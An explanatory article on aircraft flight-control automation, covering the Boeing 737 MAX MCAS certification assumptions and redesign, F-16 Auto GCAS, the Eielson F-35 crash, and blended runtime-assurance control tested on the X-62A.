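When a manufacturer certifies a flight-control function, it lists the ways the function could fail and rates the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019, ASR-19-01), Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation to maximum authority as "major" in the normal flight envelope. A major failure may weaken control, remove a backup or add to the crew's workload, and its probability must be remote.

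Engineers usually take "remote" to mean no more than about one event in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. A single vane could trigger MCAS, so the system could not have met the catastrophic standard, and Boeing's design depended on the lower rating.

The House Transportation Committee counted about 250 MAX aircraft delivered by November 2018. If each flew ten hours a day, the fleet would fly about 900,000 hours a year, and a failure at the highest rate allowed for the major category would happen about nine times a year. That is tolerable only if crews deal with it almost every time. If one crew in ten failed to, the fleet would lose about one aircraft a year.

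Boeing gave the NTSB four assumptions behind its assessment. The table sets them against the three flights.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | The captain of flight 610 countered it 21 times, but the crew never identified it |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The first officer of flight 610 pulled with 93 pounds, above the 75-pound limit for a short two-handed pull |
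| The pilot trims away heavy column forces immediately | The captain of flight 302 trimmed away only part of the first movement |
| Crews carry out the emergency procedures they have memorised | Flight 043's crew used the cutout switches after three movements, flight 302's crew used them with the aircraft still out of trim, and flight 610's crew never did |

Boeing used these assumptions for every model, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its flight-test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would trim away heavy forces at once, so that such forces would not last for "any significant duration". A manufacturer that follows this advice never has to consider a pilot who pulls harder and harder for half a minute, as flight 610's first officer did.

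### The ten-second trial

Boeing had evidence against the four-second figure. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and that he called the result "catastrophic". CBS News dates the data to 2012 and reports that six internal documents recorded the result over several years, but that Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing eventually decided pilots could react in four seconds or less, and that this helped put the failure in the major category.

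One pilot's slow response is poor evidence of how long pilots usually take. But a safety assessment has to allow for the slowest crews as well as typical ones, and a test pilot in a simulator probably reacts faster than an airline pilot who has never heard of MCAS.

A slow response also became more dangerous after the trial. Under the 0.6° limit of 2012, MCAS would have stopped by itself well before a slow pilot responded. After Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° in 2016, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for the whole ten seconds.

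Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard after that change. Aviation Week reports that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments on the updated logic. The NTSB writes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and left the rating unchanged. Both could be true if Boeing repeated some simulator trials without revising the full assessment.

### What the simulator tests left out

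Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at MCAS's rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to the movement regardless of its cause, so its tests did not include a failed angle-of-attack sensor.

The cause matters because it changes what the pilot sees and hears. On all three flights, the false reading set off the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings before MCAS could act. By the time the trim moved, the crews were dealing with what looked like a speed problem or an approaching stall. The pilots in Boeing's simulator had only one fault to notice, and its symptoms pointed to the right checklist.

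US rules require a crew alert to be easy to detect and understand even when several alerts sound together. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention, delay their responses or make them tackle problems in the wrong order. It also compares the MAX accidents with Air France 447, where French investigators found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew connect the problem with the right procedure. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design.

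The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. Its main recommendation to the FAA, out of seven, was to require Boeing, and then every manufacturer of US-certified airliners, to repeat the assessments that assume pilots respond correctly and immediately, this time with all the alerts that the failure could set off. It also recommended tested methods of checking such assumptions and displays that direct the crew to the most urgent action.

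The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not run an experiment comparing how crews respond to the same trim movement with and without the other alerts. Its conclusion that Boeing's tests were incomplete does not require that experiment, but measuring how much the other alerts affect crews' responses does. When the NTSB released the report, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

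Three flights are a small sample, but they are evidence against Boeing's assumption. If nine in ten crews responded as Boeing expected, three crews in a row would fail to do so about once in a thousand times. That calculation treats the flights as independent and typical, but two of them involved the same faulty aircraft, and investigators examined all three because of the crashes. A false activation that another crew handled quickly might never have become known.

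### Why the FAA did not catch the problem

The FAA could have challenged the four-second figure, but it lacked the information. At the FAA's request, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, examined the MAX's certification and produced the report *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. The panel included FAA members, so this criticism did not come only from outsiders.

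Under US rules, the FAA delegates much certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The panel found that Boeing employees doing this work had come under "undue pressures". PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel made 12 recommendations, including one to pay more attention to how pilots handle automation.

The House committee traced a second false assumption, about the "AOA DISAGREE" alert that was missing from most MAX aircraft. In November 2014 Boeing told its supplier, Collins, that the alert should work without the optional angle-of-attack gauge. In July 2015 Collins accidentally tied the alert to the gauge again while correcting a different fault, and Boeing tested and accepted the software without noticing. After Boeing found the error in August 2017, one employee urged the company to issue a bulletin telling pilots that the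 alert might be missing, but Boeing never did. Lion Air's manual, dated August 2018, still described the alert as working.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, and Boeing pointed out that it was never meant to prompt a specific action. But a pilot who trusted the manual could take the alert's absence as a sign that the vanes agreed. On flight 610 they differed by about 21°, and according to the manual the alert should have appeared once they had differed by more than 10° for 10 seconds.

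### The dispute over the crews

Ethiopia's EAIB concluded that MCAS had made flight 302 unrecoverable. The US and French investigators objected. The NTSB argued that proper handling under the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane" (Aviation Week), and also blamed thrust management and the airline's training (AVweb, *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*). France's BEA (2023) says both agencies asked the EAIB to present and analyse the crew's performance more fully, and that the EAIB's changes did not satisfy them.

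The agencies had interests in the outcome. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the United States, where the aircraft was designed, built and certified. France had less at stake, although a French company and General Electric jointly make the engines.

The flight recorder data supports the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered. According to the NTSB, the captain began to trim about three seconds after the first nine-second MCAS movement ended, and he only partly reversed it. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew moved the cutout switches. About 32 seconds before impact, the crew briefly pressed the trim switch twice and the stabiliser moved, so the motor still worked at high speed. At the rate recorded on flight 610, holding the switch for ten seconds would have recovered about 2 units of trim, if the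 higher air load had not slowed the motor. MCAS could not have run while the pilot held the switch, and the crew could then have cut the power again.

The procedure gives less support to the NTSB's case. The FAA's emergency directive after the Lion Air accident required crews to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. It mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column force before moving the switches, but did not require this. The captain of flight 302 would have had to recognise the importance of that option while the stick shaker was running and the aircraft was low. The runaway-stabiliser procedure also required crews to disengage the automatic thrust, which would have made the speed easier to control, so the NTSB's criticism about thrust is fair.

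The EAIB also complained that flight crews lacked documentation on MCAS. The NTSB calls this misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Pilots had written instructions, but formal training was not required, so they could have read about MCAS without ever practising how to respond to it.

The NTSB attributes flight 302's false reading to a foreign object, most likely a bird, that struck the vane and broke it off, and criticizes the EAIB for leaving out evidence of this. The cause matters for maintenance and manufacturing but makes little difference to an assessment of MCAS, which would have relied on any false reading from that vane.

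The EAIB's claim that the aircraft was unrecoverable is too strong. But Boeing's rating depended on nearly every crew responding correctly and quickly, and the existence of a good response does not show that most crews would have found it. The NTSB's own 2019 report made much the same criticism of Boeing.

### The 2020 redesign

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, once operators had installed new software and trained their pilots. FAA (2021), the agency's account of that decision, lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands as separate problems. The FAA also appointed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

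MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes. If they disagree by more than about 5.5°, the threshold in Boeing's published description, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. The vanes differed by 21° on flight 610 and 59° on flight 302, so this change alone would have prevented both accidents.

With only two vanes, the computers can detect that one reading is wrong but not which one, so they cannot outvote a bad vane the way an Airbus with three vanes can. Switching MCAS off is reasonable because pilots need it only in a rare manoeuvre. The comparison would still miss two vanes that fail in the same way, like the A321's frozen pair, whose readings were only 0.4° apart. If one vane failure in a hundred also affects the other vane, the comparison reduces false triggers about a hundredfold.

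After MCAS activates, it can now activate again only once the measured angle of attack has fallen back below the threshold. On flight 610, where the reading was stuck high, it would have activated once instead of 21 times in five minutes. A reading that jumped up and down could still trigger it several times, but only if the other vane's reading jumped too, because MCAS now compares the two.

The redesigned software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilot can always control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The original software did not account for how far the stabiliser had already moved. Boeing had told the NTSB that a pilot could return to level flight using the column or the trim, but KNKT's simulator trials showed that the column alone might not be enough. The limit makes Boeing's claim true of MCAS, so the pilot no longer has to diagnose the fault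 before the column becomes too heavy.

Even with the cap, the trim wheel would be hard to turn at high speed if something other than MCAS drove the stabiliser too far. To reduce that risk, the two flight control computers now also check each other's trim commands.

The manuals now describe MCAS to pilots, and the AOA DISAGREE alert works on every MAX. Pilots must also train in a simulator before flying the aircraft, a requirement Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid. The exercises include an unwanted stabiliser movement, trimming by hand and a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off, so pilots experience the competing warnings that Boeing left out of its original tests.

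Training is the only one of these changes that still depends on the crew recognising the problem. Practice should help them respond sooner, but pilots forget procedures they rarely use, and a pilot in a training session expects something to fail. Flight 302's crew had received instructions and used the cutout switches, but the aircraft still crashed. The software changes are stronger safeguards because they work even if the crew does not recognise the problem.

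### Better angle-of-attack data and a switch for the stick shaker

The 2020 changes stopped a failed vane from triggering MCAS, but a failed vane could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the speed and altitude displays. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a further remedy called "enhanced angle of attack", a set of software checks that each vane is behaving as a working vane should.

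The software runs five checks, called monitors, on the angle-of-attack vanes. A healthy vane should briefly swing to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then read near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A bird strike can throw a vane to a very high angle and cut the current to its heater. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and which side has failed.

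The Lion Air vane read 21° too high, so it should have failed the near-zero check. The Ethiopian vane's jump to 74.5° matches the bird-strike pattern, if the NTSB is right about the cause. These checks can also identify which of two vanes is wrong, which a simple comparison cannot do.

Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for vane failures and report that the monitors would have caught every one they found. The result is encouraging, but it is the company's own analysis, and it would mean less if the engineers designed the checks around the same failures. Boeing also does not report how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. A vane that froze at a believable angle during the climb, as happened on the A321, would probably be harder to catch than one that was badly wrong from the start.

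Boeing has also added a switch that silences the stick shaker. Canada's regulator demanded it because the noise and vibration made it harder for pilots to fly safely. Pilots can use the switch to silence a false warning, but they could also silence a true one. The AOA FAIL message should reduce that risk by showing whether a vane has failed. Boeing describes the switch as a backup for errors that the monitors don't detect.

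Congress has made these improvements mandatory and set deadlines that run from the certification of the 737-10, the largest MAX. The law also requires a way to silence overspeed alerts. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the plan, under which the FAA must also approve the design changes for the other MAX models.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026), from 20 October 2027 the FAA cannot issue an original airworthiness certificate for a MAX whose design lacks the safety upgrades, and from 20 October 2029 no US-registered MAX may fly without them. Boeing must pay for the upgrades because it holds the type certificate. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* notes that the 737-10 is the first airliner certified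 under the full requirements of a 2020 law that calls for more thorough safety assessments and human-factors evaluations.

The FAA had already certified the smallest model, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026, with changes to its flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) lists enhanced angle of attack as standard on both models, with retrofits planned for the rest of the fleet. On 4 December, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that airline service should begin the following spring. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that regulators in Canada and Europe were still completing their reviews of the 737-10, and that Canada expected to finish in early 2027.

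Most MAX aircraft in service are older models that will need the retrofit. Until an airline installs it, a crew with a failed vane may still have to work through a long checklist with the stick shaker running, although the failed vane should no longer set off MCAS.

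## Fighter aircraft that already take control from the pilot

The redesigned MCAS responds to a false reading only once, and the pilot can always overpower it with the column. Fighter pilots have accepted a much stronger intervention, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls 5 g. The pilot cannot steer in roll or yaw during the recovery. The crash of an F-35 in Alaska in January 2025 involved a different kind of takeover. False sensor readings indicated that the jet was on the ground, so its computers switched in mid-air to a control law meant for taxiing and take-off runs.

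### Load and angle-of-attack limits on fighters

Fighters have hard and soft limits too, at much higher loads than airliners. The F-16's computers hold the aircraft to about 9 g and an angle of attack of about 25°, however hard the pilot pulls. After F-16s were lost in deep stalls, the manufacturer added a manual override that gives the pilot full use of the tail once the aircraft is beyond its normal angle of attack, but does not raise the 9 g limit in ordinary manoeuvres.

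The F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, normally limits the pilot to about 7.5 g, depending on the aircraft's weight. A pilot who needs more can pull the stick almost fully back and press a paddle switch at its base, which raises the limit by a third, to about 10 g. The height lost in a pull-out varies with 1/(n − 1), where n is the load in g, so the switch cuts it by about 28%. Rogers proposed a similar override button for airliners. Lauber objected that airline pilots have almost no experience near their limit, but this objection is weaker for fighter pilots, who pull high g in routine training.

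Both limiters protect the airframe, but neither prevents the pilot from losing consciousness. At 8 g the heart struggles to push blood to the brain. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, a load the limiter allowed. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. The instructor learned that the computer had done this only when he watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

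### Why warnings were not enough

Controlled flight into terrain, or flying a working aircraft into the ground, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). It happens when pilots lose track of which way is up, concentrate too long on a target or black out.

Earlier systems warned the pilot and left the recovery to them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why warnings were not enough. They are prone to false alarms, which wear down pilots' trust. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to them, and a disoriented one may misread them or pull the wrong way.

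Engineers had an automatic system working on a test F-16 in the 1980s, but it took almost thirty years to reach ordinary squadrons. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, attributes the delay to data storage that was not good enough for operational aircraft. According to Airman Magazine, the system was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of how it interpreted its accident data.

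In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed those data and found that the earlier study had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. Once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes also calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, and NLR says that the savings finally persuaded the Pentagon.

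### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

1. The computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its height and what it knows of the aircraft's performance.
2. It compares that path with a digital terrain map stored on board.
3. As the aircraft nears the point where it must recover, two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, move towards each other on the head-up display, a glass screen in front of the pilot.
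4. If the pilot does nothing, the computer waits until almost the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground.
5. It then rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the computer returns control to the pilot.

An F-16 diving at 60° and 450 knots loses about 660 feet every second. By the pull-out formula, a steady 5 g pull out of that dive takes about 2,200 feet, which the aircraft would otherwise cover in 3.4 seconds. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, the computer has to start the recovery by about 2,900 feet above the ground.

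The trigger can be written as a time margin:

t = (h − Δh) / w

Here h is the height above the terrain, Δh is the height the recovery needs and w is the rate of descent. When t reaches zero, a full recovery only just clears the ground. The margin has to cover any uncertainty in h. An error of 100 feet changes t by 0.15 seconds in the 60° dive, but by about 1.5 seconds in a 5° dive at the same speed. In a shallow dive over badly mapped ground, the computer would therefore have to act noticeably early to be safe.

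The computer also cannot avoid a hill or mast that is missing from its map. But a false Auto GCAS recovery usually does less damage than a false MCAS activation, because it takes the aircraft away from the ground for a few seconds and then ends, whereas the original MCAS pushed the aircraft towards the ground and could start again.

### Why nuisance activations matter more than recoveries

Auto GCAS has three requirements, which Airman Magazine lists in order of priority.

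- Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
- Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation without the system acting.
- Prevent collisions.

Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, describe the developers' view that avoiding collisions is the system's lowest priority, below preventing nuisance activations. The most practical reason is that pilots can turn the system off, as Lyons and colleagues point out. If one pilot in ten switched off a perfect system because it was annoying, it would prevent 90% of ground collisions. The developers aimed to prevent up to 98% with a system that pilots would leave on.

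Nuisance activations could also easily outnumber real ones. Auto GCAS has about one confirmed save a year across more than 600 F-16s. If each aircraft flies 200 hours a year, that is one save in roughly 120,000 flight hours. A system that interrupted pilots needlessly once every 1,000 hours would do so about 120 times for each aircraft it saved. Some of those interruptions would come during an attack or in close formation, where an unexpected 5 g pull could cause a collision.

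Developers therefore had to find out how late an automatic recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. In the flight tests that Lyons and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and began a recovery by hand when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled earlier or later than they intended. The computer has to act between the comfort threshold and the last moment when recovery is possible, a period called the nuisance budget.

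Earlier efforts had measured the threshold as a height above the ground. Height is a poor guide because an aircraft at 500 feet and 450 knots is less than a second from impact in a 60° dive but more than seven seconds from it in a 5° dive. The researchers found that a threshold measured in time was the same for all aircraft, because the calculation already includes each aircraft's recovery performance.

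The tests also showed that pilots want a recovery to be aggressive as well as late, which fits how a pilot would fly the escape. Airbus worries that airline crews do the opposite and pull gently at first. A weaker pull would have to start earlier and would use up the budget.

### The override that test pilots gave up

The engineers who tested the system in the 1980s and 1990s first let the pilot override it at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. NLR writes that extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. Mark Skoog, an engineer on the programme, said they found that in low flying over terrain, even a slight stick input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the height the system was protecting, and that the aircraft lost hundreds of feet from an override of 0.3 seconds.

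That figure is plausible. At 660 feet per second, the aircraft covers about 200 feet in 0.3 seconds, and it then needs more time to build the load up again. A startled or disoriented pilot can move the stick by reflex, so a system built to rescue such a pilot cannot treat every movement as a deliberate override.

The final design locks the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery. The pilot can still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, which can only help the aircraft clear the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student in Arizona, apparently the one in Airman Magazine's account, who regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled more g.

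A pilot can cancel the recovery completely by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The first officer of Lion Air 610 pulled with 93 pounds and did not stop MCAS, so the fighter's override is far easier to use, although its recovery system has much more authority while it is acting. The override also requires a deliberate action that a flinch is unlikely to produce.

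The pilot can strengthen the recovery freely and end it on purpose, but cannot weaken it by accident, so it is neither a hard limit nor a soft one. Control passes to the computer and back in one step, whereas the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for research, blends pilot and computer commands.

### Saves and failures

Before the system went into service, the developers flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Airman Magazine. If the recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 550. That rate measures whether the manoeuvre works once it starts, in conditions that the testers chose. The 98% figure estimates the share of past accidents that the system would have prevented.

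Airman Magazine reported a fourth save in May 2016. By 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed now counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed's Israeli arm announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s and said the system had saved at least that many aircraft and pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

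The Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, and it has already saved more than 10 lives. But it saved ten aircraft in its first six years and only two in the next six. The public count may be out of date, or fewer pilots may be getting into trouble, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

The counts of saves also don't give a success rate, because neither AFRL nor Lockheed reports how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. Their accounts include no confirmed crash of that kind, but a system that aims to prevent 98% of them should eventually miss one, and it cannot help a pilot who has turned it off. Taiwan's loss of an F-16V in January 2026 does not count as a failure of the system. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force had not yet begun to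 install it on its F-16Vs, and that a computer failure could have caused the crash.

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and the programme office estimates that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life. The F-16's version is still being expanded and upgraded, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

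### What pilots think of it

*Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a slide presentation by a US Air Force speaker, describes "fierce resistance" from fighter pilots despite the lives the system might save. It attributes their later trust to several things, including interviews and surveys of pilots, a design that lets them see what the system is about to do, and repeated redesign.

Lyons and colleagues studied this more closely through an online survey and interviews with 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. They also valued having seen the system work reliably in tests, the chevrons that let them anticipate a recovery, and the manoeuvre itself, because pilots already learn to make a wings-level 5 g pull.

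Fifteen test pilots are a small and favourable sample. They had watched the system work many times, and one of the researchers, Skoog, had helped to develop it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, studied operational fighter pilots, who are a better group to ask because they fly with the system on ordinary missions. An Air Force research programme on trust also sent out a large survey on Auto GCAS and newer forms of autonomy, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. How often pilots switch the system off would be a more direct measure of trust than any survey.

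Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who always expects to be saved might fly more aggressively and might use the chevrons to judge how low they can go. The developers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots take more risks, the 98% estimate no longer applies, because it comes from accidents in which nobody was relying on a rescue.

### The F-35 at Eielson

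On 28 January 2025, an F-35A crashed during a training mission at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The Air Force released its investigation on 26 August. The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025) attributes the crash to water in the hydraulic fluid, which froze and made the landing gear malfunction.

The nose gear did not retract fully after take-off, and when the pilot lowered it again the wheel jammed at an angle. He flew near the base for about 50 minutes while on a conference call with Lockheed engineers. He then tried two touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again, to knock the wheel straight. Neither worked, and ice had meanwhile stopped the main gear legs from extending fully.

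Sensors on the landing-gear legs detect whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight. They give the same reading for a leg that cannot extend as for a leg on the runway. After the second touch-and-go, the readings indicated that the jet was on the ground, and the computers switched to the ground control law. The aircraft became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected safely.

A separate ground law is reasonable. In flight, a computer typically keeps moving the control surfaces until the aircraft responds as the pilot asked. With the wheels on the runway, the aircraft cannot respond in the same way, so the surfaces could move to their limits and pitch the nose up sharply at take-off. Engineers therefore reduce or remove this correction on the ground. Modern fighters depend on it in the air because designers give them little natural stability to make them more agile.

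In the 1993 Warsaw accident, the A320's software made the opposite error and was too slow to register a landing. Requiring more evidence that an aircraft has landed reduces the risk of it entering ground mode in flight, but delays braking. Ice gave the F-35 consistent false readings, much as it had frozen two of the vanes on Lufthansa's A321. Comparing the F-35's readings with its height above the ground might have exposed the error.

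| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered | F-35 at Eielson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted path meets the stored terrain map | High reading from one angle-of-attack vane | Landing gear sensors register weight on the wheels |
| Action | One recovery, then control returns to the pilot | Nose-down trim, which could repeat | Ground control law for as long as the readings last |
| Override | Paddle switch or a 19-pound push | Trim switch, for five seconds at a time, or cutout switches | None that saved the aircraft |
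| Notice while acting or about to act | Chevrons close on the display | No message, only the moving trim wheel and a heavy column | Loss of control |

MCAS and the F-35's ground control law both responded to false evidence about the aircraft's state. MCAS was easier to trigger wrongly, since one faulty angle-of-attack vane was enough. The F-35's law was harder to override. The 737 crews at least had cutout switches, but the F-35's pilot had no comparable option once the control law had changed, so the pilot's last useful decision was whether to touch the runway a second time.

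Lockheed had warned in an April 2024 maintenance newsletter that the sensors could give false readings in extreme cold and make the aircraft hard to control. The investigators concluded that if the people on the conference call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have recommended a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go.

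## Sharing control between pilot and computer by formula

The F-35's computers switched control laws in a single step at Eielson, and Auto GCAS also takes over an F-16 in one step. A research system called Guardrails shifts control gradually, using a formula that gives the computer a larger share as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's flight tests in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The formula works only if the computer has the right data. A separate study of the 737 MAX addresses bad data by checking the sensors before MCAS may act.

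### Runtime assurance

Guardrails is a form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a pilot or autopilot and substitutes or blends in a safe command near a limit. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the monitor must keep the aircraft within its limits and, as far as that allows, stay close to what the pilot or autopilot asked for. Auto GCAS is one of the paper's examples.

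Engineers like this arrangement because they can prove things about a simple monitor that they cannot prove about a neural network or a person. They can also update the autopilot without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the monitor adds to confidence in the autopilot but does not replace it.

The monitor has to look ahead because a jet that has not yet crossed a boundary may already be unable to avoid crossing it. A jet flying straight at a boundary at 400 knots has to turn through 90° to avoid crossing it. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed and φ is the bank angle, which gives about 8,200 feet at 60° of bank and 3,800 feet at 75°. If the jet is limited to 4 g and is 3,000 feet from the boundary, it can no longer avoid crossing with a level turn.

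The X-62A already had a cruder monitor. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, a safety pilot is always aboard and can disengage the test system.

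Safety trips suit flight tests, but each one interrupts whatever the pilot or software was doing. The Guardrails team wanted an aircraft that could fly along a limit for as long as the pilot liked.

### How the blend works

Guardrails repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. The computer predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now. On the X-62A this was a level 180° turn, in whichever direction was shorter.
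2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that predicted path, and checks that the path ends in a safe state. The result is the safety margin, h.
3. It converts h into a number between 0 and 1, called λ, which is the computer's share of control.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre's command in that proportion.

The two formulas are:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

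λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

The constant β sets how quickly the computer's share, λ, falls as the margin grows. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the pilot's command has no effect.

Suppose β is 0.5 per second and the margin is measured in seconds. The pilot rolls towards a boundary at 40° per second, while the backup manoeuvre is a roll away from it at 20° per second.

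| Margin | Computer's share (λ) | Roll rate commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.7% | 39.6°/s towards the boundary |
| 5 s | 8% | 35.1°/s towards |
| 2 s | 37% | 17.9°/s towards |
| 1 s | 61% | 3.6°/s towards |
| 0.5 s | 78% | 6.7°/s away |
| 0 s | 100% | 20°/s away |

The two commands cancel when λ is two thirds, at a margin of about 0.8 seconds. If the pilot rolls twice as hard, they cancel at 0.45 seconds. Extra effort therefore brings the aircraft closer to the boundary, as it would with a soft limit. But Guardrails is a hard limit, because the pilot's share shrinks to zero as the margin does, so no amount of effort takes the aircraft across.

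λ depends on the state of the aircraft and not on what the pilot is asking for. Near a limit, the formula therefore dilutes every command, including one that would have been safe. Another type of runtime assurance avoids this by calculating, at each moment, the safe command closest to the pilot's. Molnar, Ames and others had tried that approach in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), using a simulated X-62A with a neural network at the controls. It requires the computer to work out how the margin changes with every part of the aircraft's state, which becomes expensive for a detailed aircraft model. Blending needs only the margin itself.

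### What happened in flight

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, pilots completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, trying to break each limit. Singletary and colleagues report that the system succeeded in all 14, apart from small overshoots in load factor.

| Limit tested | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
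| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Stayed inside, with λ always below 1 |
| Vertical boundary | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it while flying alongside | Stayed inside, with λ close to 1 |
| Boundary, altitude floor and load factor together | Attacked the boundary repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | Stayed inside the boundary and above the floor, with slight load-factor overshoots |

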